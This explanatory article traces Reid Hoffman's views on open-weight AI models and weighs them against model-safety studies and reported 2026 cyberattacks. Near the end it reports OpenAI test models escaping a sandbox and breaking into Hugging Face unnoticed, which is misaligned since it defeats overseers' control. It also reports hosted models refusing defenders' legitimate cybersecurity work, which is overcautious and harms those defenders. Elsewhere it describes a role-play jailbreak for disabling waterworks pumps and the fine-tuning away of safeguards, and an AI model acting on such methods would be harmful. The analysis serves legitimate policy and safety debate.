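# Reid Hoffman on open-weight AI models and their misuse

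## What Hoffman has said about open weights since 2023

Reid Hoffman, an American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded LinkedIn, has argued since at least 2023 that companies should build artificial intelligence and put it into people's hands quickly. He is much warier of publishing powerful models in a form that anyone can download and alter. He fears that rogue states, terrorists and criminals, whom he calls "bad actors", would be among those who download them.

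Hoffman's career has put him on several sides of this question. He sat for years on the board of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and publishes its code for anyone to reuse. He was an early donor to OpenAI and served on its board until 2023. The donation brought him no shares, but his charitable foundation later invested in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary (Goldman, 2025, *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*), and any gains go to his philanthropy. He co-founded Inflection with Mustafa Suleyman. The startup launched a chatbot called Pi in May 2023 and later gave up training large models, at which point Suleyman left for Microsoft. Hoffman also has a stake in Anthropic and has been a director of Microsoft for about a decade. In June 2026, he said in a podcast interview (Masters of Scale, *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*) that he would not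 stand for reelection to Microsoft's board and would leave at the end of the year. He has a financial interest in the question because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all sell access to models that customers cannot download.

### Weights, and what it means to release them

The core of a model like the ones behind ChatGPT is its weights, billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell hosted access, which means users send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor those requests, restrict them, or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

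Many people, usually including Hoffman and his interviewers, call open-weight models "open source". The phrase comes from software, where it means publishing human-readable code that anyone may inspect, change and reuse. People can't read a file of weights in that way, and Hoffman argued in January 2025 that weights differ from code.

In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, the smaller of which runs on a MacBook. Shipper's *Vibe Check* gives the example of using it on a long flight with no wifi. A passenger who relies on ChatGPT would have to wait until landing. The laptop owner also gains some privacy, because no company sees the requests, and no company can close the account. This is as convenient for someone planning a break-in as it is for someone drafting emails.

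A downloader can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training that alters an existing model's behavior, takes far less computing power than building a model from nothing. A law office might fine-tune a model to write in its house style. Somebody else might use the same technique to remove the model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. Saxe (2026) accepts this point in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us less safe*, even though he wants American companies to release more open-weight models. He writes that attackers can make an open model more useful to them than a closed one by stripping out the safety training and training it for attacks. He doubts that they will rely heavily on hosted models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse and block it.

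A developer also cannot take back a release. Even the 32 companies and industry groups that signed a statement in favor of open weights in July 2026 acknowledged that developers cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

The danger of a given release depends on its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what is already possible with other models, tools and published information. A new open-weight model that can explain a well-known software flaw adds almost no risk if a search engine turns up the same explanation. If the model can find unknown flaws and write working attacks for someone who cannot program, and no other available tool can, it adds a great deal. To assess marginal risk, researchers have to compare what people can do with and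 without the model.

### 2023 and 2024: "less safe"

Hoffman made his bluntest remark about open weights while answering a question about something else. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him on 9 May 2023 for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023). Cowen asked whether every party in a coalition government should be able to use the government's AI. Hoffman thought so, and said he had helped start OpenAI to bring safe AI to as many people and organizations as possible, including political parties. Cowen pointed out that OpenAI had kept some parts closed.

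"Yes, because you have to do safety," Hoffman replied. He said people had misread the "open" in the company's name as meaning open source, when it meant "open access with safety provisions", that is, hosted access. He added that open source "is actually not safe. It's less safe."

Those last two sentences make different claims. "Not safe" is a judgment about open release itself, while "less safe" is a comparison with hosted models. The comparison is much easier to defend, since a developer who hosts a model can monitor users and cut them off, which a publisher of weights can't do. Hoffman seems to have corrected himself mid-answer. He gave no reason for either version, and Cowen then changed the subject.

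Hoffman gave some of his reasoning elsewhere in the conversation. He said he had advised Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, and Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, that talk of slowing AI down was itself dangerous, and that they should watch for AI in the hands of "bad actors". Cowen said that nobody can sue Google if a bomber learns to build a bomb from its search results, and asked how the law should treat language models. Hoffman proposed a large set of safety tests. The developer would be responsible for harms that the tests covered, and the individual user for the rest.

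That rule is simple to apply to a hosted model, which stays in the form the developer tested, but harder to apply to open weights. A developer could publish weights that had passed every test, and within days a stranger could fine-tune the safeguards away. Hoffman did not say who would then be responsible, and Cowen did not ask.

Later Cowen asked him whether the future was open-source or proprietary, and in what proportion. Hoffman was unsure of the proportion but thought that "both will be amplified". He named safety as one reason some models would stay proprietary. His other reasons were commercial: access to very large amounts of computing power, to certain customers and to certain business models. When Cowen suggested that the biggest winners from AI might be ambitious young Kenyans with a cheap open-source model, Hoffman agreed, though he gave much of the credit to global connectivity.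 Although he called open source less safe in the same conversation, he did not suggest that anyone should stop it.

A year later, the argument over open models had split Silicon Valley's investors into camps. Forbes' *Inside Silicon Valley influence battle for AI future* (2024) places Hoffman alongside the investor Vinod Khosla and opposite a group around Marc Andreessen that the magazine called "open-source absolutists". Hoffman used milder language, saying he wanted the fastest route to acceleration "while taking intelligent risks" and wanted few "bad people, like criminals" to benefit. A reader could take that as a case against publishing weights, but he didn't name any type of model in the remark.

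### 2025: DeepSeek and a letter for small open models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that rivaled OpenAI's o1, then among the best at step-by-step reasoning. Goldman interviewed Hoffman for Fortune at the end of that month and asked what he made of the buzz, whether China's progress worried him, and whether open-sourcing such a model was a good thing.

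He spent most of his answer on competition. He said DeepSeek showed how strong Chinese talent was and why America had to stay in the lead. As far as he understood, the company had needed access to ChatGPT to train its model, and he expected large models to be used more often to train "really effective smaller models". On the third question, he said open-sourcing had "a bunch of benefits" for research institutions and other development. His main concern was whether the model was "easily deployable and retrainable" in ways that would help rogue states, terrorists or criminals. He added that there was as yet "an absence of testing data".

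This answer is more careful than the one he gave Cowen. It explains how the model could be misused, which he had not done in 2023. "Deployable" means that a hostile group can run the model without asking anyone, and "retrainable" means that it can fine-tune the model for its own ends. He also treated the danger as an open question. He presumably used the phrase about testing data to mean evidence on what such a group could do with DeepSeek's model that it could not do before. This is a question of marginal risk, though he did not use the term. He never quite told Goldman whether the release had been a good thing.

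Nine days later he was among the signatories of a letter, written ahead of an AI summit in Paris, that asked for more open models. The first ten signatories were technology executives and investors, including Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, the main online marketplace for AI models, and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models. Kahn (2025) reports in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter* that they called for public data sets, for incentives to develop "smaller, open AI models", and for open-source AI to become more transparent, safer and more accessible.

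The letter is consistent with his other remarks if small models are weak, because a weak model would be of little use to a terrorist. But he had just told Goldman that large models would produce very effective small ones, and he has not said what limit he would set if size no longer indicates capability. His signature on a group letter is also weaker evidence of his views than his own words, since signatories rarely agree with every line.

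He seems to have welcomed gpt-oss as well. Traders Union's *Reid Hoffman notes U.S. open-source AI progress matching China*, an undated summary of one of his social media posts, reports that he praised gpt-oss as a match for the Chinese models Qwen and Kimi K2. The summary quotes almost nothing from the post, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, he viewed this American open-weight release chiefly in terms of competition with China, much as he had viewed DeepSeek's.

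### 2026: Kimi and cyber warfare

Hoffman's next comment on an open-weight model was about its quality, not its safety. On 17 June 2026 he spoke on the podcast *Pioneers of AI* with Rana el Kaliouby, an investor who calls him a mentor and whose fund he has invested in. She asked which AI startups could survive once companies like Anthropic sold the same services. Hoffman said that a startup might try switching to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot, but that Kimi was not as good. He said that a model 85 percent as good "kind of rounds to zero" when the work is valuable enough.

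Later in the conversation, Hoffman discussed safety in relation to two hosted models, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which the US government had just made the company pull from the market on security grounds. He thought this was broadly bad news because he could see no principle or predictable rule behind it. But he also saw some good in it, according to the Masters of Scale transcript, because "major threats" such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism deserved attention and, where necessary, intervention. The order worked because Anthropic controlled the servers its models ran on. If the weights had been public, the company could have stopped offering the download, but every existing copy would have kept running. Hoffman did not make this comparison, though it would have helped his case against open release.

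Five weeks later, on 22 July, Hoffman (2026) published the essay "Asymmetric Cyber Warfare is Here" in his Substack newsletter. Its summary line reads, "AI helps attackers first and defenders second." Hoffman adds that the danger lies in the period before defenders catch up, and that this period has started. Neither the title nor the summary mentions open weights.

The essay appeared during a busy week for open models. Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to release its weights by the 27th. The industry statement in favor of open weights came out on the 24th. Microsoft, with Hoffman still on its board, had shepherded the statement, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, and OpenAI signed it later. Two companies in which Hoffman has a role or a stake thus took a public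 position friendlier to open weights than his own remarks had been.

### What changed and what stayed the same

His underlying worry has hardly changed in three years. In 2023, 2025 and 2026 he talked about people who would misuse AI in familiar ways, such as hacking, bombs or biological attack. He told Cowen that his concern about letting autonomous bots loose was "just cyber hacking and other kinds of things" and not a threat to human existence. He has opposed slowing AI down throughout.

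Hoffman has become more specific about the danger of open-weight models. In 2023 he called open source "less safe" without explaining why. By January 2025 he was describing a possible danger that researchers had yet to test. In December 2026 he said that open-weight models stripped of their safety limits had probably played a part in attacks on French supermarkets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*). He has also become more willing to say what open models are good for, though the Kenyan exchange suggests that he never thought them useless.

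Hoffman's two most direct statements, his reply to Cowen about OpenAI's name and the part of his Fortune answer about open-sourcing, total about 75 words. He was speaking off the cuff, and neither interviewer followed up. Such remarks are good evidence of what worries him and how he ranks those worries, but poor evidence of what he would have a government or company do. In his interviews with Cowen, Goldman and el Kaliouby, he did not say which models are too capable to publish, who should test them, or what result should block a release. Nor did he say what the US government could do about weights that a company in Beijing has already put online.

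## Why he favors fast deployment but not open release of every model

On 30 January 2025, the day before Fortune published his remarks on DeepSeek, Hoffman explained how he thinks weights differ from code in a lecture at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. Deven Parekh, the investor who chaired the event, asked how anyone could regulate an open-source model that runs on a phone. Hoffman replied that this was one reason to be "cautious and evaluative about what we open source", according to the transcript, *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025).

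Hoffman thought the name "open source" misled people when applied to AI models. Outsiders who read published code can find safety problems and help fix them, but published weights, he said, bring "a utility benefit" and no real "analytic benefit". Published weights also let somebody easily rework the model to advise on making and delivering anthrax.

His case for deploying AI quickly comes from other parts of the lecture, from his 2025 book *Superagency*, and from a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023). He has not set the whole argument out in one place. Pieced together, it has six premises:

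1. Delay withholds large benefits from people who need them, and hands the lead to less careful developers.
2. Developers learn how a technology goes wrong mostly by deploying it and correcting it.
3. A few possible harms are so severe that society should guard against them in advance.
4. People can retrain published weights to cause those harms.
5. More capable AI, built by careful developers, will strengthen defense.
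6. Publishing weights does not help outsiders make a model safer, as publishing code does.

If all six hold, companies should deploy quickly through hosted access and publish a model's weights only after checking what people could do with them.

### The cost of delay

Hoffman uses "superagency" to mean what happens when many people gain the same new power at once, so that each benefits from the others' power as well as their own. His example is the car, which lets its owner travel farther and also lets a doctor visit a sick child who can't be moved. He expects AI to spread benefits in the same way.

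In the lecture, he described four attitudes to AI. Doomers want to stop it, gloomers think it is coming and will be bad, and zoomers want as much of it as possible, as fast as possible. Hoffman calls himself a "bloomer", who wants to speed AI up while being "smart about risks". He said he could already foresee every smartphone having a medical assistant that was better than the average family doctor and cost under $5 an hour to run. He blames any suffering before it arrives on the people who could have built it sooner.

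Hosted access can deliver that assistant to anyone with an internet connection, but it does less for people without one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal, using a model small enough to run on a phone. Such a tool is far less dangerous than a model that gives advice on anthrax, and nothing Hoffman has said suggests he would object to it. Still, the example shows that the harm caused by delay is sometimes a reason to publish weights.

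He also thinks that slowing down is itself dangerous. He told Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, how he had answered friends who were calling for a pause. The developers who worry about harm would stop, he said, and the others would carry on and take the lead. The Next Big Idea Club's *What Could Possibly Go Right?* presents the book's version of this argument, which is that global coordination on a ban is hard and gets harder as the technology gets more powerful.

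This argument depends on careful developers being in the lead, and Hoffman has money in several of the companies he would call careful. Greenberg also pointed out that the people most worried about AI would not be building it. Hoffman partly agreed, though he said many of those who warn most loudly are building it too.

Withholding weights has a weakness in common with a pause, because DeepSeek and Moonshot can still publish their weights if OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private. Hoffman can still oppose a pause and favor withholding without contradicting himself, since a company that pauses gives up its lead, while one that withholds its weights can go on improving its models. But he can't expect restraint by a few American companies to keep capable weights off the internet. He accepted this in 2023, when Greenberg predicted that open models would trail the best closed ones by perhaps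 six months or a year and that nobody could stop them. Hoffman said that "to some degree, we have to live with it", though he still wanted to "contain open source as much as we can".

China makes him even more impatient. He said in the lecture that American export controls on chips were slowing Chinese developers but not stopping them. He thought DeepSeek's well-known low cost figure made sense only for its final training run, while the larger sums quoted for other models included all the earlier experiments. He concluded that enormous computing power was still a major advantage, and he asked which country's technology should set the world's standard. Releasing weights for free is one way to set a standard, but he did not say whether American companies should compete with DeepSeek that way.

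### Learning from use, with exceptions

Hoffman also uses the car as his model for regulation. Manufacturers put cars on the road, people saw what went wrong, and governments eventually required seatbelts over the industry's objections. This approach, called iterative deployment, means releasing a technology early, watching what happens and fixing problems as they appear. He prefers it to rules based on imagining "all million things that could possibly go wrong".

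Hoffman wants the government to choose a harm, measure it and set a penalty that rises with the damage. His example was terrorist videos on social media. A platform would pay little if one person saw such a video, more if 10,000 did and still more if 100,000 did, and its engineers would work out how to avoid the penalty.

But he doesn't want to learn about every danger this way. When Parekh asked what he would do if he were in charge of AI regulation, Hoffman said he would first protect against rogue states, terrorists and criminals who might take down the power grid, because the impact would be extreme. For most other things, he wanted monitoring. Liedtke (2025) reports a similar rule of thumb in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*. Hoffman compares a risk with that of driving to the airport and doesn't worry much if the two are about the same size, but he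 thinks a possible threat to human existence deserves more protective effort.

In that interview he agreed that it was time to ease up on the Biden administration's regulation of technology. In the lecture, published three days later, he called Biden's executive order on AI "very well developed" and praised its requirements for security plans and adversarial testing. He most likely wants few rules, aimed at the worst harms.

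The comparison with cars is reasonable for harms that happen a little at a time. Crashes happened one by one, and engineers learned something from each before the next. An anthrax attack could kill thousands before anyone learned anything. Hoffman's exception for extreme harms deals with this, but it also means that no one can use the history of seatbelts to decide whether to publish the weights of a model that could help with such an attack.

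### A fault found a month after launch

The ability to correct a product connects Hoffman's enthusiasm for deployment to his caution about weights, and he came close to saying so himself. He gave Cowen no reason for calling open source less safe, but five weeks later he gave Greenberg two. He said that nobody knew how to stop people from retraining an open model to remove its guardrails, and that a company that runs its model as a service can study the logs and strengthen the model against the tricks it finds there. His worry about retraining predates DeepSeek's release by at least a year and a half.

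Elsewhere in the conversation, he said developers discover such tricks by "deploying, measuring, learning and then improving". He did not connect these remarks or mention that a developer can't recall published weights. He probably distrusts open release because it breaks the cycle he relies on to make AI safe, but this is an inference.

Suppose a company launches a model on 1 March. On 1 April someone discovers that it will explain how to disable the pumps at a real waterworks if asked to play a retired engineer reminiscing about his career.

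When someone finds a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, the company hosting the model can search its logs for similar requests and see which accounts made them. It can block the jailbreak the same day, train a corrected version and switch every customer to it at once. If the correction fails, the company can withdraw the model, though it can't take back answers the model has already given. The US government ordered such a withdrawal on 11 June 2026 for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Fortune (2026) reports that the order suspended all foreign nationals' access after Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned about a jailbreak in Fable 5.

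The company has no logs of what people do with a downloaded model on their own machines, so it will hear about the engineer trick only if someone reports it. It can then publish a corrected version. A school or hospital that uses the model will probably install it, but somebody who wants to attack a waterworks will keep the March copy.

The result would be different if the model often recommended the wrong dose of a common medicine. Almost everyone running the old version would want the new one, so a corrected download would solve most of the problem. Iterative deployment can work fairly well for open weights when a fault hurts the user, but it fails when the user wants to keep the fault, as Hoffman's bad actors would.

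### Who answers for a modified model

The liability rule Hoffman proposed to Cowen in 2023 runs into the same difficulty. Under it, developers would be responsible only for harms covered by agreed safety tests. He wanted the tests to ensure that getting a model's help with a bomb was difficult, though perhaps not impossible, and he expected an arms race with people trying to get around the tests. In the hosted version of the waterworks case, the company would be responsible if the tests covered attacks on utilities. If they didn't, the user would be responsible, and the testers could add the engineer trick to the next edition.

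Suppose a stranger downloads the model, fine-tunes away its safeguards and passes it to an attacker. If the original developer is still responsible, it has to test what its model will do after hostile retraining as well as before. Under that rule, a company that could not make its safeguards survive retraining would be reckless to publish a dangerous model. If the stranger counts as the new developer, the rule works well enough for a firm that sells a customized model to lawyers, because the firm is easy to identify, but it does little about an anonymous criminal. Making only the attacker responsible adds almost nothing, because sabotaging a waterworks is already a crime.

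Hoffman told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that developers should be liable where they are much better than individuals at providing safety. Only the original developer can prevent every later modification, by not releasing the model's weights. Applied strictly, the principle would make the developer liable for any misuse that cheap fine-tuning predictably makes possible. That would discourage open release far more than anything Hoffman has explicitly proposed.

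He also expected an early law to require every AI to have a person who owns and governs it, to create a chain of accountability. Cowen, who was asking about autonomous bots, objected that the owner might go bankrupt or the bot might come from Estonia and be impossible to trace. His objection applies equally to a file of weights that strangers pass around. Hoffman's sliding scale of penalties has a related problem, since nobody can count the harmful requests made to a model running on someone's own laptop.

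### Defense instead of delay

Hoffman usually proposes countering the misuse of AI with more AI. He told Cowen that a phone could warn its owner that a call sounding like their child asking for money might be a scam. When Greenberg said that attackers would move to whichever channel had the weakest protection, Hoffman agreed and suggested a "defense assistant" connected to both a person's email and text messages. He held the same view in December 2026, when, Lichtenberg reports, he told a Fortune conference that the answer to cyberattacks was to put the most intense computing and work into defense, and that slowing down would not help anyone predict the future.

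In the summary line of his July 2026 essay, Hoffman put attackers first and defenders second, and his conference remarks suggest one reason for this gap in timing. He said that keeping encryption secure against AI would mean upgrading algorithms regularly, and that the encryption built into chips would be the slowest part to fix. Defenders have to replace equipment in a great many buildings, while an attacker needs only one working method. Defenders may not have long, since Mozilla puts the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, at about 4.4 months.

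Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face discovered intruders in its network, it tried to analyze the break-in with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then turned to Chinese open-weight models, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. A hosting company could avoid this problem by giving defenders wider access, and Saxe argues that closed models should offer strong cybersecurity capabilities widely, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. The incident therefore suggests that hosted access, as companies now run it, does not always favor the defense, but it is weak evidence against hosting itself.

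### What outsiders learn from weights

The weakest premise is that publishing weights brings no analytic benefit. Hoffman was right, though, that open weights usually fall short of open source. Mozilla, on whose board he once sat, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the recipe for its training data, which the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code. A few developers publish all of this, including the research institute Ai2 with its OLMo models.

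But people can learn a good deal from weights alone, and Hoffman gave an example a few minutes after the anthrax remark. He suggested comparing DeepSeek's hosted service with the same model run independently to see Chinese censorship at work. Parekh mentioned questions about Tiananmen. Nobody outside DeepSeek could run that comparison if the company had kept its weights private. In the Fortune interview published the next day, Hoffman also said that open models benefit research institutions, which would be hard to explain if open weights had no analytic benefit at all.

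Researchers can look inside an open model as well as prompt it. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work, trained a tool to separate the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3-8B into distinct features. The company labeled the features in plain language, then changed what the model wrote by adjusting them. Customers who send requests to a hosted model normally can't do this.

Problems are still much harder to find and fix in weights than in code. Researchers who find a suspicious feature in a network can't rewrite a few faulty lines and let others check the correction, as programmers can, and they often can't tell from the usual measures whether the feature reflects anything complex that the model learned. Without the training data, it is also hard to trace unwanted behavior to its source. Hoffman's distinction therefore holds as a matter of degree. The "evaluative" approach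 he recommends would have to weigh the benefit of what researchers can learn from a model's weights against what an attacker could do with them.

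## What model tests and reported attacks show

Hoffman said in January 2025 that there was no testing data on DeepSeek's model. At the time, developers usually tested an open-weight model by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals. But people who download a model can remove its safeguards, so the count shows only how an unaltered copy behaves. Researchers have since run tests closer to what Hoffman was asking for, and two incidents in 2026 gave both sides of the argument something to cite.

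### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing requests, then trained it further for biology and, separately, for hacking. They assumed an attacker with expertise and a seven-figure computing budget who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch.

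They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. This tested marginal risk, because if Kimi K2 could already do as much, publishing gpt-oss would add little risk. They also compared gpt-oss with o3, then one of OpenAI's best hosted models. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

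The retrained model almost never refused requests and kept its general ability. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the safety-trained model scored zero because it would not answer, while the retrained one beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, the retrained model roughly matched o3 and averaged three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with a web browser.

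The hacking results were much weaker. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" problems, which involve breaking into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level problems barely changed and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, which required many steps in sequence, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that to solve three-quarters of the professional problems, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each. Someone searching published code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably could not.

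Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not advance it much, and OpenAI published the weights. OpenAI was testing its own product, though SecureBio's involvement is some reassurance. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for government testing of every model above a certain level of capability, open or closed, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

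The researchers did not retrain other open models for harmful use, so the study probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of them. It also does not show what attackers could do with DeepSeek's model, which was Hoffman's question. The danger from gpt-oss could be greater than the tests suggested, because the training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and a determined attacker might build better tools around the model. The error margins on some tests were also several points wide.

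Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each release adds little, so someone who looked only at the latest increase would approve all ten, even though the tenth model scores 18 points higher than the first.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

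Fine-tuning can quickly remove a model's refusals because the withheld knowledge is still in the weights. A developer could instead try to keep that knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The team came from the University of Oxford, the British government's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models.

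The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, roughly a seventeenth as many as the larger gpt-oss. One model learned from the full data. For the others, the team filtered out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter discarded about 8 percent of the documents, and filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The team then gave the models a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

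The filtered models did much worse on that test and no worse on unrelated ones. When the team tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. Researchers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

Filtering partly addresses the retraining problem Hoffman raised with Greenberg, at least for biology. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. None of the defenses the team tried withstood an attacker who both supplied such information and fine-tuned the model.

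The models were also weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half the questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. A frontier model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, and tests on small models can't show whether it would.

OpenAI used milder filtering for gpt-oss, removing hazardous material and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Half of a large collection is probably still enough to learn from, so developers may have to remove nearly everything on a subject for filtering to work.

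### How long closed models stay ahead

Gpt-oss is now sixteen months old, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best open-weight models can do today. The lag between open and closed models gives a rough idea of when an open model will catch up with a given closed one. The research group Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on general benchmarks, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

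Suppose a developer showed in April 2026 that a model available only to selected customers could carry out a new kind of cyberattack. An open-weight equivalent would be expected in October or November 2026 using Epoch's gap of six to seven months, or in July using Raschka's three months. Epoch's figure suits this example better because it measures hacking ability. Raschka also compared open models with the best closed models available to the public, and a restricted model may be ahead of those.

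These dates are estimates based on past averages. An open model might catch up early on one skill and late on another. Even if an equivalent appeared in October, an attack that month could have used an older model, a hosted one or no AI at all.

The lag matters to Hoffman's argument mainly because it is the time defenders can gain when companies withhold weights. If American companies keep a model private and Chinese developers match it half a year later, defenders have had about six months to find and fix the flaws that the model can exploit. This helps if they use the time for repairs. In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues cited a lag of six to twelve months, so defenders may have less time than they used to, although the estimates are based on different measurements.

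### Refrigerators in France

On the night of 11 October 2026, someone raised the defrost temperatures on refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets and other large stores. Large amounts of food spoiled, and fires broke out in at least 15 cases. Hoffman brought up the attacks at a Fortune conference on 7 December. "I don't have any inside information," he said, "but it seemed to be an Iranian attack." Lichtenberg reports that Hoffman thought the attackers had probably used open-weight models stripped of their safety limits. This is a paraphrase, so the report doesn't show Hoffman's exact words or how sure he sounded.

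The evidence that Iran was behind the attacks is fairly strong. In CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), the French body that coordinates the response to cyber crises blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command. It gave four reasons:

- The attackers' infrastructure had also scouted other industrial equipment, using techniques the unit was known for.
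- They searched for targets with a tool the unit habitually uses.
- An outlet for the unit's propaganda publicized the attack by 13 October.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi in the attackers' infrastructure.

The Paris prosecutor's office also concluded that the attack served Iran, according to CBS News' *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says*. Iranian officials called the accusations "baseless and biased," according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). Two pro-Russian groups had claimed responsibility five days before France named Iran, but Lazzaroni (2026) noted in *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos* that nobody had proved their claim.

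The evidence that the attackers used an open-weight model is much weaker. None of the four French reasons involves AI, and CERT-FR's description of the attack does not mention it. The attackers may not have needed AI. The security company Sekoia counted about 1,700 refrigeration systems of the affected brand in France that anyone could reach over the internet. Most ran outdated software with known flaws. IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026) describes the problem as exposure rather than sophistication.

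Shahid Kaveh also had plenty of experience. According to CERT-FR, the unit had possessed scripts for finding and controlling industrial equipment since at least June 2024. In March and April 2026 it claimed a sabotage campaign whose targets included Israeli refrigeration equipment. By Epoch's figure, open-weight models would take about another half a year to match a hacking ability first shown that April. If a model did help the unit in October, the marginal risk would depend on how much faster or more widely it let the unit work, since the unit had already claimed attacks on refrigeration equipment.

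Some evidence supports Hoffman. Sekoia found a new exploit, a working method of attack, in use against the same brand of controller. A capable model might help write one, though skilled hackers also do this unaided. Sabin (2026) reports in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* that researchers have found Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure. The security company Recorded Future tracks a group that probably belongs to Shahid Kaveh and has found that the group now runs AI tools on its own infrastructure, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). The group's members had earlier relied on personal chatbot accounts, some of which OpenAI banned in October 2024.

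Hoffman would expect this sequence, in which a company cuts off hackers and they move to tools it can't see. But the researchers said they had not independently connected the group's infrastructure to the French attacks. AI tools on a hacker's own server can also send requests to a hosted model, so the tools' location does not show whether the model has open weights. Hoffman's view is plausible, but the public case against Iran does little to support the part of it about open-weight models.

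### The break-in at Hugging Face

Closed models carried out the attack in the other incident. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then used a previously unknown exploit to break into Hugging Face. Perrigo reports that no OpenAI employee directed the attack and that nobody at the company knew about it for several days.

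A year earlier, o3 and the retrained gpt-oss could not get through a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's results from August 2025 may have been accurate at the time, but they are no reason for reassurance about a model published now. If the lag Epoch reports holds, an open-weight equivalent of the July models would appear in January or February 2027. It could take longer, since those models were still in testing and may have been well ahead of anything on sale.

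The incident is awkward for Hoffman because it involved none of the bad actors he warns about. OpenAI had not published the weights, and its staff still failed to notice what the models were doing. Hosted access lets a company monitor its customers, but that doesn't help if it isn't watching its own experiments closely enough. Keeping the weights private still had some value, since OpenAI could presumably shut the models down once it found out.

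After a hosted model refused to help, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which may have mattered more than the Irregular Warfare Initiative's account suggests. Perrigo reports the company's claim that it could not have detected the intrusion without an open-weight model. If the company is right, the attack might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. But Hugging Face has long campaigned for open AI, so it is hardly neutral on the question.

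The hosted model's refusal was also a matter of policy. Perrigo writes that the best hosted models generally refuse cybersecurity requests, partly because the White House fears the models would help America's adversaries.

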